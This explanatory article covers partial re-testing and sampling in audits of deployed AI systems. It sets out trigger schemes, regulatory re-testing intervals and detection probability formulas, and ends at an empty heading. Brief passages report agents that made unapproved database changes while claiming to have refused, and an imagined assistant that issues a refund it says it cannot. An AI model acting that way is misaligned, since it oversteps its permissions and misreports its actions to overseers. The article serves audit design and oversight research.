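# Sampling and partial re-testing in audits of deployed AI systems, and how well they detect rare failures

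## What partial re-testing is and what it leaves untested

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI audit as a systematic assessment of an AI system, or of the way people build and use it, against technical, organisational, legal or ethical criteria. An auditor who returns to a system already in use can re-test all of it, or re-test part of it and rely on earlier results for the rest. Partial re-testing costs less, but it may miss rare or unnoticed failures. How often it misses them is not well known. No field trial seems to have compared the two approaches on AI systems, so the evidence must come from probability theory, simulations, experiments, incident reports and inspection in other industries.

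Suppose an online retailer runs its customer-service assistant on a language model rented from an outside supplier. The retailer keeps a list of 100 obligations, which are testable requirements that the system must meet. An obligation may come from a law, a standard, a contract or the developer's own policy. One requires the assistant to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Others forbid it to show one customer's order to another, or to promise a refund that the returns policy rules out.

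Obligations are hard to make testable because a different wording can produce a different verdict. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US criminal courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in its false positives, while the developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. An assistant can also follow a rule as written but defeat its purpose. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a rule that an agent must check usage before refuelling. The agent followed the rule in all 181 runs where it applied, but in one of them it checked usage and then refuelled contrary to the reading. The paper's methods found no failure in 49 other runs, but the paper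 does not call those runs compliant, because each method detects only the kind of failure it targets. Similarly, an audit of all 100 obligations does not test for harms that are missing from the list.

Within the list, the concern is the latent failure, a breach of an obligation that exists but that nobody has yet detected.

### Ways to choose what to re-test

A full periodic audit tests every obligation at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. Partial re-testing is any scheme that tests only some obligations in each round and carries earlier results forward for the rest. Suppose the retailer's auditor carries out a full audit in January and finds 97 obligations met and three breached, and the retailer repairs the three. If the auditor uses partial re-testing in July, it needs a way to choose which obligations to test.

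In a change-triggered re-test, the auditor tests an obligation because something thought to affect it has changed. In June the retailer rewrites its returns policy and edits the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The auditor judges that 12 obligations about returns and refunds depend on those texts, and tests them. This works only if the auditor hears of the change and traces it to the right obligations. If the longer instructions also cause the assistant to omit the notice that it is a machine, the auditor will miss the failure, because nobody connected that obligation with refunds and so it was not tested.

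In a breach-triggered re-test, the auditor tests an obligation again because an auditor or the developer recently found it breached. In July, this adds re-tests of the three failures from January. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of practitioners, describes how re-testing this way saves work. A first audit takes substantial exploratory work, because the auditor must decide what to test, build a sequence of prompts that provokes the failure, and work out why the result counts as one. After that, the auditor can run the same sequence again whenever the system changes, as software engineers do with regression tests. The auditor avoids the exploratory work by returning to places where somebody has already found a failure, so a breach trigger gives no reason to look anywhere else.

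The random component is a set of obligations picked by chance, regardless of any trigger. If the auditor draws five of the 85 obligations that no trigger selected, each of the 85 has only a one in 17 chance of being tested in July. But the retailer cannot predict the draw and so cannot prepare for it, and the draw is the only part of the July round that produces fresh evidence about obligations that everyone assumes the retailer is meeting. In total, the auditor tests 20 obligations and carries forward the January results for the other 80.

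### Choosing obligations and choosing cases

The auditor still has to decide how many cases to run for each of the 20 obligations. A case is one prompt, decision or task. For the retailer, it is one conversation. This decision is easy to confuse with the choice of obligations. For example, "we tested a 20% sample" could mean a fifth of the obligations or a fifth of the logged conversations.

An audit can miss a failure at either point. If in July the auditor leaves out the ban on showing one customer's order to another, a breach of it stays hidden however careful the rest of the work is. If the auditor includes the ban, detection depends largely on the case failure rate, the share of cases in which the system breaches the obligation. At a rate of one conversation in 2,000, fifty test conversations will most likely show no breach, while a retailer with 10,000 conversations a day exposes about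 five orders daily.

The number of obligations tested and the number of conversations run on each draw on the same budget. With 5,000 graded conversations, an auditor can run 50 for each of 100 obligations or 250 for each of 20, so partial re-testing can allow more conversations on the obligations where the auditor expects trouble. Even 250 is few for detecting a breach that occurs once in 2,000 conversations. A full periodic audit covers every obligation but can still run too few conversations on each to detect a rare breach.

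*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise separates the problem of choosing test inputs from that of auditing for several criteria or repeatedly over time. Reusing test data in successive audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees, and using fresh data for each audit does not by itself control false alarms across many tests. The problem is harder when earlier results influence how many audits follow, as they do in a breach-triggered scheme, so an auditor using such a scheme cannot interpret each new result in isolation.

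### Why auditors re-test only a part

The most obvious reason for partial re-testing is the expert time a full re-test would take. A program can check whether the assistant printed a full card number, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether it dealt properly with a customer who reports an injury. At five minutes each, 5,000 conversations would take more than 400 hours to read. Owotogbe and colleagues also note that thorough robustness testing can require so much computation, running time and infrastructure that it limits how much testing takes place, and therefore how strong the evidence is.

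For developers of the most capable models, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, audits of how the model behaves need scarce specialists and repeated testing. These audits also interfere most with releases, and their findings go out of date fastest. Audits of a company's decision-making take fewer resources, and their findings stay current for longer. The audits that most need repeating are therefore the hardest to repeat, which is a large part of the appeal of selective re-testing.

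Frequent updates make the problem worse. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the research group Epoch AI of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, there would be roughly three releases between annual audits. The retailer's own edits to instructions and documents add to the supplier's changes.

Audits also disrupt the audited firm. A formal audit often takes several weeks, and each additional round takes engineers and safety staff away from safety work for more interviews, document requests and follow-up on repairs. Gomez and colleagues borrow the term "assurance fatigue" for the result of auditing too often. They would keep annual audits as the baseline and reserve quarterly ones for high-risk areas, or for the period after a trigger such as a safety incident or an unexpected capability gain. They base their argument on professional standards and the literature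 on internal audit, not on measured costs from AI companies. A retailer with no training pipeline to inspect would also avoid part of the burden they describe.

Automated checks that run continuously suit logs and access controls well, but where an obligation needs a human grader, someone still has to decide when re-testing it is worth the grader's time. Gomez and colleagues rate continuous auditing as the most technically demanding and least mature of their options. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that one-time certification is insufficient for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), but also says that the techniques for auditing them continuously at scale are in their infancy.

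### What a carried-forward pass assumes

An auditor who carries 80 results forward from January assumes that an earlier pass still holds where no trigger has fired. That assumption can be wrong even if nothing has changed. If January's 50 conversations happened to miss the exposed orders, the pass was wrong from the start, and the auditor has no new chance to catch the mistake in later rounds that carry it forward.

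*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) is about the step from benchmark scores to claims about real use, but its criteria for combining findings also help examine the assumption that an earlier pass still holds. Two findings can be combined in one argument only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence bridges the difference. A January pass and a claim about July differ in period. They also differ in object if the model has changed, and in population if the assistant now serves customers in another country. An auditor who carries the pass forward assumes that none of these differences matters for that obligation.

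Relying on an earlier test instead of repeating it is reasonable in some settings. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, allows financial auditors to do this for a fully automated control if they have verified that it has not changed and the wider controls over program changes still work. A program that calculates interest gives the same answer to the same input every time, and a firm with good records knows when someone has edited it.

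An assistant built on a language model doesn't fit that description well. Its outputs vary from run to run, so a prompt that passed in January can fail in July even if nothing has changed. The same weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's outputs, serve all 100 obligations, so a change made for one can affect any of the others. The supplier may also change the model without notice, in which case no change trigger is activated.

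*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) holds that an audit can show only that one model met a rule on one date. Other parts of a deployed system change too. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) says a long-lived agent depends on things such as tools, data sources, permissions, prompts and workflows, and warns that small, isolated changes in them can add up to larger vulnerabilities. The hardest failures may not produce an error message, and the staff who rely on the agent may have no access to its logs.

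Most of the 80 obligations might hold for years, in which case their carried-forward passes would usually be correct. That depends on the onset rate, which is how often per year a system begins to breach an obligation it used to meet. An auditor who never re-tests an obligation learns nothing about its onset rate.

### Measures for comparing schemes

The case failure rate and the onset rate describe the system. Judging an audit scheme requires measures of what it finds and when.

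Detection probability is the probability that an audit finds at least one instance of a failure that is present. Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to its discovery. A scheme can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A very thorough audit every three years may find nearly every failure, but some of them nearly three years after they start. If the assistant starts exposing five orders a day in February and nobody tests that obligation until the following January, the delay is 11 months, and well over 1,500 customers lose some privacy.

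Schemes that rely on triggers are limited by trigger coverage, the share of latent failures that lie in obligations the trigger selects for re-testing. Suppose the assistant has five latent failures in July, and two of them are among the 15 obligations selected because of a change or an earlier breach. Trigger coverage is then 40%, and extra conversations on those 15 obligations cannot reveal the other three failures. The auditor cannot calculate trigger coverage directly, because it depends on failures nobody has detected. The auditor has to estimate it by testing outside the trigger, so the random component is useful beyond the failures it happens to catch. At five obligations a round, however, the estimate will take a long time to become useful.

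Test sensitivity is the probability that a test reports a failure when the failure occurs during the test. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran AI agents with write access to simulated business databases, where some changes needed prior approval. One family of models made such a change while declaring that it had refused. A grader working from the transcript would have scored those runs as safe refusals, and only comparing the database before and after showed the changes. The retailer's equivalent would be an assistant that writes "I can't issue that refund" and then issues it. An auditor who grades only the conversations could test the right obligation, run enough cases to provoke the breach many times, and still record a pass.

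## What current rules and standards require to be re-tested

Auditors who reuse a passing result from one audit to the next, instead of re-testing, need a limit on how long they can do so. Few AI rules set such a limit for each obligation. Some fix the date of the next audit but leave much of its content open, and others tie re-testing to changes and incidents without fixing a date. Financial auditing has the clearest limit.

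### The three-audit rule in financial auditing

International Standard on Auditing 330 (ISA 330) covers how financial auditors respond to the risk that a company's accounts are wrong. Part of that work is testing controls, which are procedures such as a second signature on large payments. An auditor may rely on a test from an earlier year, but only after establishing that the control has not changed significantly since then. To establish this, the auditor must observe or inspect as well as ask the staff. If a change has made the old evidence irrelevant, the auditor must test the control again in the current audit. If nothing has changed, the auditor must still test it at least once in every third audit.

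Under the rule, auditors must test some controls in every audit, so they cannot test everything in the first year and nothing in the next two. If a control addresses what the standard calls a significant risk, the evidence must come from the current period. The guidance also favours shorter intervals between tests where a control depends heavily on people or the company's wider controls are weak.

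Under this rule, the retailer's auditor, who works in half-yearly rounds, would have to test all 100 obligations within 18 months, or three rounds. That takes about 34 obligations a round, so a round of 20 would be too small. The number would be higher if triggers require re-testing some obligations during that period. Showing one customer's order to another would probably count as a significant risk. If so, the auditor would test the ban on it in every round.

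ISA 330 therefore requires auditors to re-test a control when it has changed or when a maximum interval has passed, except that controls over the most serious risks must be tested in every audit that relies on them. It has no random component. AS 2201, the US standard that lets auditors rely on unchanged automated controls, comes closer, since it says auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

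Like AS 2201, ISA 330's rule applies only partly to AI, because a retailer that rents its model may have no way to see its supplier's changes. ISA 330 also does not base its three-audit figure on a measured onset rate, so it gives no reason to think that three is right for a language model.

### Rules that fix a date

New York City's Local Law 144 has the simplest timetable. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how it scores them.

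This is a full periodic audit, but it covers very few obligations, so a tool that rejects candidates because of a disability could pass every year. The city's rules also let the auditor leave a group out of the comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The exemption is understandable because small samples make such comparisons unreliable, but it also means that a breach confined to a small group can go undetected even if every audit is done on time.

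Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly audits of the developers of the most capable AI models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an independent third party examine their models' risks and mitigations every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the report within 30 days. California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no equivalent requirement.

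A yearly audit may not have to re-test everything each year. The Illinois audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. In US accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the rules for auditing private companies, which contain the same three-audit allowance as ISA 330. An auditor could argue that the phrase permits carrying forward some earlier test results, but a regulator could reply that an allowance designed for payment controls should not apply to tests of model behaviour. No established standards for auditing frontier AI resolve this question.

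An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly required each large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year and to describe how it determines when a modification to a model is substantial enough to require new disclosures. Under that wording, the developer rather than the auditor decides which modifications are substantial enough.

Certification schemes can require more frequent tests because companies join them by choice. A certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months. If each quarterly round repeats the whole set of tests, a failure that starts just after one round will go untested for about three months.

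ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, so its auditors mostly examine processes and records. They might check that the retailer has a procedure for testing its assistant before an update, without asking the assistant any questions themselves. As with other management systems, certification follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, under which the certification body carries out a full audit every three years and a smaller surveillance visit in each year between.

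The surveillance visit is a form of partial re-testing. Auditors need not cover the whole system, but they must check what has changed and how the organisation dealt with earlier nonconformities. They must also plan their visits to cover representative areas regularly. An area that has not changed and has no record of problems could still go three years between examinations.

ETSI TS 104 008, a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, instead bases the assessment of AI systems on continuous auditing. In principle this removes the long gap between audits, but the actual gap depends on how often each measurement runs.

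### Re-testing by trigger in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, re-assessment depends more on changes to a system than on a fixed schedule. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, do not yet apply. Once they do, a provider will have to assess such a system before putting it on the market and again after any substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

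The definition of a substantial change is partly circular. The duty to reassess arises only if a change affects compliance, but the provider has to test for compliance to know whether it does. A provider who edits a hiring tool's instructions and sees no reason for concern could conclude in good faith that the change was not substantial.

Post-market monitoring is meant to cover some of this gap. Providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and use it to check that the system still complies. The Act does not set a schedule for re-testing compliance with each obligation. If an outside body must certify the system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. Most providers of hiring tools and similar products will assess their own compliance, so they will have no certificate that expires.

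The most detailed trigger scheme is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which concerns the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters say they assumed that the underlying duties would fall on about five to 15 providers. The chapter therefore does not cover the retailer, though it may cover the supplier of the retailer's model.

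The Commission has been able to enforce the rules behind the Code since 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code may also change, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* says it will be reviewed at least every two years.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has two levels of testing. At the lighter level, the developer runs evaluations, often automated, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its own safety framework. A trigger point might be the passage of time, an amount of training computation, or the release of the model to more users. These evaluations need not meet the Code's standards of rigour.

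The fuller level has four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks (large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model), analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and normally involve independent outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

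A developer must complete this process before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the process when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, new uses of the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If the developer itself makes such a change, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the changed model. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish.

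Another example on the list is a material improvement in test methods. This trigger is unusual because it can apply even when the model has not changed. Suppose the retailer's auditors start comparing the database before and after each conversation, and find refunds that the assistant claimed to have refused. This trigger would reopen January's passes, which would stand under a scheme that required re-testing only when the assistant changed.

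Developers may complete even the fuller process "without needing to duplicate parts" of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A full assessment under the Code can therefore amount to partial re-testing, and the developer has to judge which old results are still sound.

Developers must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They do not have to do so if the model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, and the tools and access it has are all unchanged since the last report, or if a more capable model is due on the market within a month. An unchanged model can therefore go without a full reassessment indefinitely, provided that no other trigger applies.

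The Code's one firm yearly duty is a review of procedures. At least every 12 months, the developer must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. The review could reveal that a test never took place, but it doesn't require anyone to run the test again. A developer could schedule lighter evaluations by time, but it would also choose the interval.

Nearly all of these triggers depend on what the developer knows, and a latent failure gives nobody reasonable grounds to believe that something is wrong. The Code relies on monitoring after release to supply those grounds, using methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and free access for independent evaluators. The evaluators are probably the most useful of these for finding failures that nobody suspects, because they can test behaviour that no trigger has flagged. The Code doesn't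 specify how much they must test, or a minimum number of cases for the developer's own evaluations, although it lists "large enough sample sizes" and statistical power as ways to show that a result is sound.

### Relief for models judged similarly safe

The Code also lets a developer carry results from a "safe reference model" over to another model. A safe reference model must either have completed the full process, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

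A second model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no difference between the two models that would materially raise the risk. The developer has to allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

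A model that qualifies for every identified risk needs no six-monthly update, and the developer does not need outside evaluators for any risk on which the model qualifies. The reasoning is strongest for risks that grow with a model's ability. If the reference model could not give useful help with a biological weapon, a model that knows less biology probably can't either.

It is weaker for failures of conduct. An agent may change a database without approval because of how its developer trained it, and a low score on a test of ability would not reveal that. The third condition covers differences in behavioural tendencies as well as abilities, but only if they are known. If nobody has tested the new model for unapproved changes, there may be no known difference to report.

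A mistake about the reference model also affects every model that relies on it. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. An incident can shorten this period, because a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is an example of grounds for reassessment. A failure found by re-testing, without an incident, might not have the same effect. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the full process, so the first assessment that later models rely on may be much less thorough.

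### How long an unchanged obligation may go untested

The table gives the position as of early October 2026. It assumes that no incident or other trigger brings the test forward.

| Regime | What prompts a re-test | Longest time an unchanged obligation may go untested |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 330 (financial audits) | A change to the control, a significant risk, or the third audit | Three years if audits are yearly; one year for significant risks |
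| New York City, Local Law 144 | The calendar | One year, for the bias comparisons only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The calendar, from 2028 | Audits are yearly; the limit for a single obligation depends on the auditing standards applied |
| AIUC-1 | The calendar | Three months, if each round repeats every technical test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yearly visits, changes and earlier failures to conform | Up to three years for an area outside the yearly visits |
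| ETSI TS 104 008 | Continuous auditing | Depends on how often each measurement runs |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet applicable) | A substantial modification | No fixed limit where the provider assesses itself; four or five years where a certificate is needed |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Changes, incidents and better test methods | No fixed limit for an unchanged model |

The periods are not fully comparable because the regimes test different things. New York's one-year period applies to a few statistics about a single tool, while the three-year period under ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's procedures. A short interval also does not determine how many cases the auditor runs. The effect of a maximum interval on the number of undetected breaches depends on how often new breaches begin.

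### Matching frequency to the speed of change

None of these regimes adjusts its interval to how quickly each part of an AI system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing so in audits of the leading AI developers, and argues that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Brundage and colleagues propose three schedules for auditing. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and incident handling in depth once or twice a year, because these change slowly. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would continuously track whatever changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour through its public interface or the way people use it, and raise an alert when the system departs from what the auditors certified. Brundage and colleagues add that the schedule should depend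 on the effect on risk and the level of assurance sought, as well as the speed of change.

For the retailer, this might mean a yearly review of how staff approve changes, another review whenever the returns policy or the model changes, and constant automated checks for card numbers in the assistant's replies. Constant monitoring would cost the retailer too much for obligations that can change quickly but need a human grader.

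Under the same proposal, each certificate would name the conditions it rests on, including the model version, the safety settings and how the company makes the model available. Companies would warn auditors of coming changes. A material change would automatically suspend the certificate or lower its level until someone reviewed it, whereas an ordinary carried-forward pass stays valid until someone objects.

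Brundage and colleagues cite precedents in information security, where certified organisations must keep their controls working continuously, and in aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. They acknowledge that AI systems may change far more often than products in other regulated industries, and that their behaviour can shift subtly or gradually.

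The proposal is better suited to catching failures that begin with a change than failures that the first audit missed. If an auditor overlooks a weakness in how a company handles incidents, and the company changes nothing, the slow timetable leaves that weakness undetected the longest. Random checks would help, but Brundage and colleagues mention random sampling mainly as a way to detect withheld information, in logs and similar records, at the highest levels of assurance, which they do not yet consider feasible.

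The scheme also needs a definition of a material change. Financial auditors can express materiality as a sum of money, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification of an AI system, including how large a change in capability would have to be. If the threshold is too low, every edit to the retailer's instructions suspends its certificate, and the auditor has to return to close to constant full audits. A threshold that is too high would treat the June edit, which caused the assistant to stop identifying itself as a machine, as routine, and the assistant's earlier pass would remain valid.

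## How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

Probability theory gives the number of cases an auditor needs, once the auditor has decided how rare a breach is worth finding.

### The chance of seeing at least one breach

Suppose the retailer's assistant breaches an obligation in a share p of its conversations, and the auditor examines n conversations picked at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − p of being clean. If the conversations are independent of one another, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability is therefore

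1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an assistant exposes another customer's order in one conversation in 2,000, p is 0.0005. Testing 50 conversations has a 2.5% chance of finding a breach, and testing 250 has a chance of about 12%. If the auditor used the whole July budget of 5,000 conversations on this one obligation, the chance would be 92%.

To find the sample size n that gives 95% detection at a failure rate p, the auditor solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. That is 299 cases for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. At five minutes a case, a human grader would need roughly 25, 250 or 2,500 hours to test one obligation.

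Auditors can test some obligations together on the same cases. Every conversation shows whether the assistant says it is a machine and whether it prints a card number, so one random sample of logged conversations can test both. Auditors need separate cases for an obligation about injured customers, because few ordinary conversations mention an injury.

### What a clean result shows

After n cases with no failures, an auditor can calculate how high the failure rate p could be without making that result surprising. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a run with no failures would have a 5% probability, so the equation is again (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

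The 50 clean conversations in January put the upper limit on the breach rate at about 6%. With 250 clean conversations, the limit falls to 1.2%, but a retailer with 10,000 conversations a day could still have nearly 120 breaches daily. A pass that the auditor carries forward from January shows only that the rate was probably below 6%, and the audit report would be more useful if it gave that figure.

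The 95% describes how often the method works. If 20 obligations each had a failure rate exactly at the limit, about one would still produce a clean sample. The 95% does not mean that this particular obligation has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before testing.

### Choosing obligations at random

The arithmetic changes slightly when the auditor samples obligations, because the list is finite and the auditor tests no obligation twice. Suppose the retailer's list has grown to 200 obligations, two of which are in breach, and the auditor tests 40 at random. Assume for now that testing a breached obligation always reveals the breach. The sample misses the first breached obligation with probability 160/200, and then misses the second with probability 159/199. The chance of missing both is the product, 64%, so the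 auditor has a 36% chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to test 155 of the 200 obligations.

In general, if K of N obligations are in breach and the auditor tests n, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric formula. Financial auditors call the method discovery sampling when they use it to look for at least one example of a serious error, such as a forged invoice.

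The number of tests needed depends heavily on how many obligations are in breach. If ten of the 200 are in breach, testing 51 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is in breach, the same chance requires 190 tests. Random selection is therefore good at revealing that compliance is generally poor, but not especially good at finding an isolated breach. In the retailer's July round, three latent failures lay among the 85 obligations that no trigger selected. A random draw of five from those 85 had a 17% chance of including at least one of the failures.

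### Spreading a fixed number of cases

When an auditor samples both obligations and cases, the probability of finding a breach is the probability of selecting the breached obligation multiplied by the probability that its sampled cases include a failure. Suppose one of the 200 obligations is in breach, with a case failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the auditor tests 40 obligations at random with 300 cases each. The auditor has a 20% chance of selecting the breached obligation and, if it is selected, a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 cases. The audit therefore has about a 5% chance of finding the breach, after 12,000 cases.

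A full audit with the same 12,000 cases could run 60 on every obligation. It would have a 5.8% chance of detecting this breach, barely better than the partial audit. The table shows that the two audits compare very differently on more common failures. Its last column gives the trigger coverage an auditor would need to match the full audit when choosing 40 obligations by trigger.

| Case failure rate | Full audit: 200 obligations, 60 cases each | Random choice: 40 obligations, 300 cases each | Trigger coverage needed to match the full audit |
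|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.8% | 20% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 19% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60% | 0.59% | 20% |

Sixty cases will almost certainly reveal a breach that happens one time in ten, unless the audit leaves out that obligation. Full coverage is therefore most valuable for frequent but unsuspected breaches. When breaches are very rare, each extra case adds about the same small chance of finding one, whichever obligation it tests. A trigger that picks obligations only slightly better than chance is then more likely to find the breach than the full audit, though both will probably miss it.

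These figures measure effort only by the number of cases. Testing another obligation also takes exploratory work to set up, which favours testing fewer obligations. The figures cover only one round, and a scheme that draws new obligations each round has more chances to find a failure.

### Why real detection is usually lower

The figures so far assume that the grader catches every breach in the test. If the grader catches only a share s of them, the auditor should replace p with p × s. For example, if the grader catches half, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 appears as 1 in 2,000, and the sample needed for 95% detection rises from 2,995 to 5,990.

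That correction works only if the grader misses each breach independently and at random. Khurdi's agents made unapproved changes that they claimed to have refused, and no number of transcripts would have revealed them. If there is a 50% chance that a grader cannot detect a certain kind of breach at all, the probability of finding one stays below 50% however large the sample.

Cases that resemble one another also count for less than their number suggests. Suppose the auditor writes 30 customer stories and a program produces ten wordings of each, making 300 conversations. If the assistant handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size of

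n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten wordings and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 conversations are worth about 55 independent ones. The chance of detecting a 1 in 100 failure falls from 95% to about 42%. The adjustment was designed for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide for rare events, and the auditor seldom knows ρ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, offer a more cautious approach. They build the assessor's doubts about independence into the calculation, and derive conservative limits on the failure rate from a run of clean tests.

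Test cases may also differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. If the retailer's auditor writes test questions in tidy English, while customers type fragments on their phones, the 3/n limit applies only to questions written like the auditor's.

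### Putting more cases where failures are likely

An auditor who knows something about where breaches occur can do much better than simple random sampling. Suppose the assistant exposes orders only in conversations on accounts shared by two people. Suppose also that these conversations make up 1% of traffic and 5% of them expose an order. The overall rate is then 1 in 2,000, and a random sample of 300 conversations has a 14% chance of including a breach.

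In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the conversations into types and samples each type separately. If the auditor samples each type in proportion to its share of traffic, three of the 300 conversations come from shared accounts and detection stays at about 14%. Detection improves when the auditor samples shared accounts more heavily than that. With ten types and 30 conversations from each, it rises to 79%. With 150 conversations from shared accounts, it exceeds 99.9%, but only 150 remain for the other 99% of traffic, where the breach might lie. The even split is safer when the auditor is unsure where the breach is, because it leaves 270 conversations for the other nine types.

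A clean result from a deliberately difficult sample can still support a claim about ordinary use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives two conditions for this. Within each type of case, the test cases must have the same mix as in real use, and the types given extra weight must be the ones that fail more often. The failure rate in testing is then at least as high as the rate in use, so an upper limit on the first is also an upper limit on the second. Either condition can fail, for example if the auditor is wrong about which conversations are difficult.

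### A sampling plan for AI laboratories

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the basic formula to a new kind of audit in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that AI now writes so much of the code at leading laboratories that the staff responsible no longer understand it. Auditors would select a piece of research or engineering work and question the staff responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work.

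They calculate how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for a quarter. That number is suited to detecting their main worry, a general loss of understanding across a laboratory, and a single failure would lead to closer scrutiny. But 17 audits would have only a 16% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of the work. When failure rates are low, they recommend auditing work that shows signs of risk, such as little human review.

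The table treats failures as independent, but a team that does not understand one of its projects may well not understand the next. If most failures are in one team, 17 audits could miss them more often than the table implies. Sampling across organisational units, which Bodkin and colleagues also suggest, would reduce this risk. Their auditors may decide after preparation not to question a team, but they may not drop work selected at random. Without that rule, the random component would gradually become another selection based on judgement about where trouble is likely.

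The calculation also assumes that a team always fails an audit of work it understands poorly. To stop people from studying for the examination, the auditors would prepare without giving notice and hold the meeting soon after announcing it. If a fifth of the teams that should fail still passed, detection at the 25% rate would drop only from 99% to about 98%, because failures at that rate are common enough for the sample to catch one even with an imperfect test.

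### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

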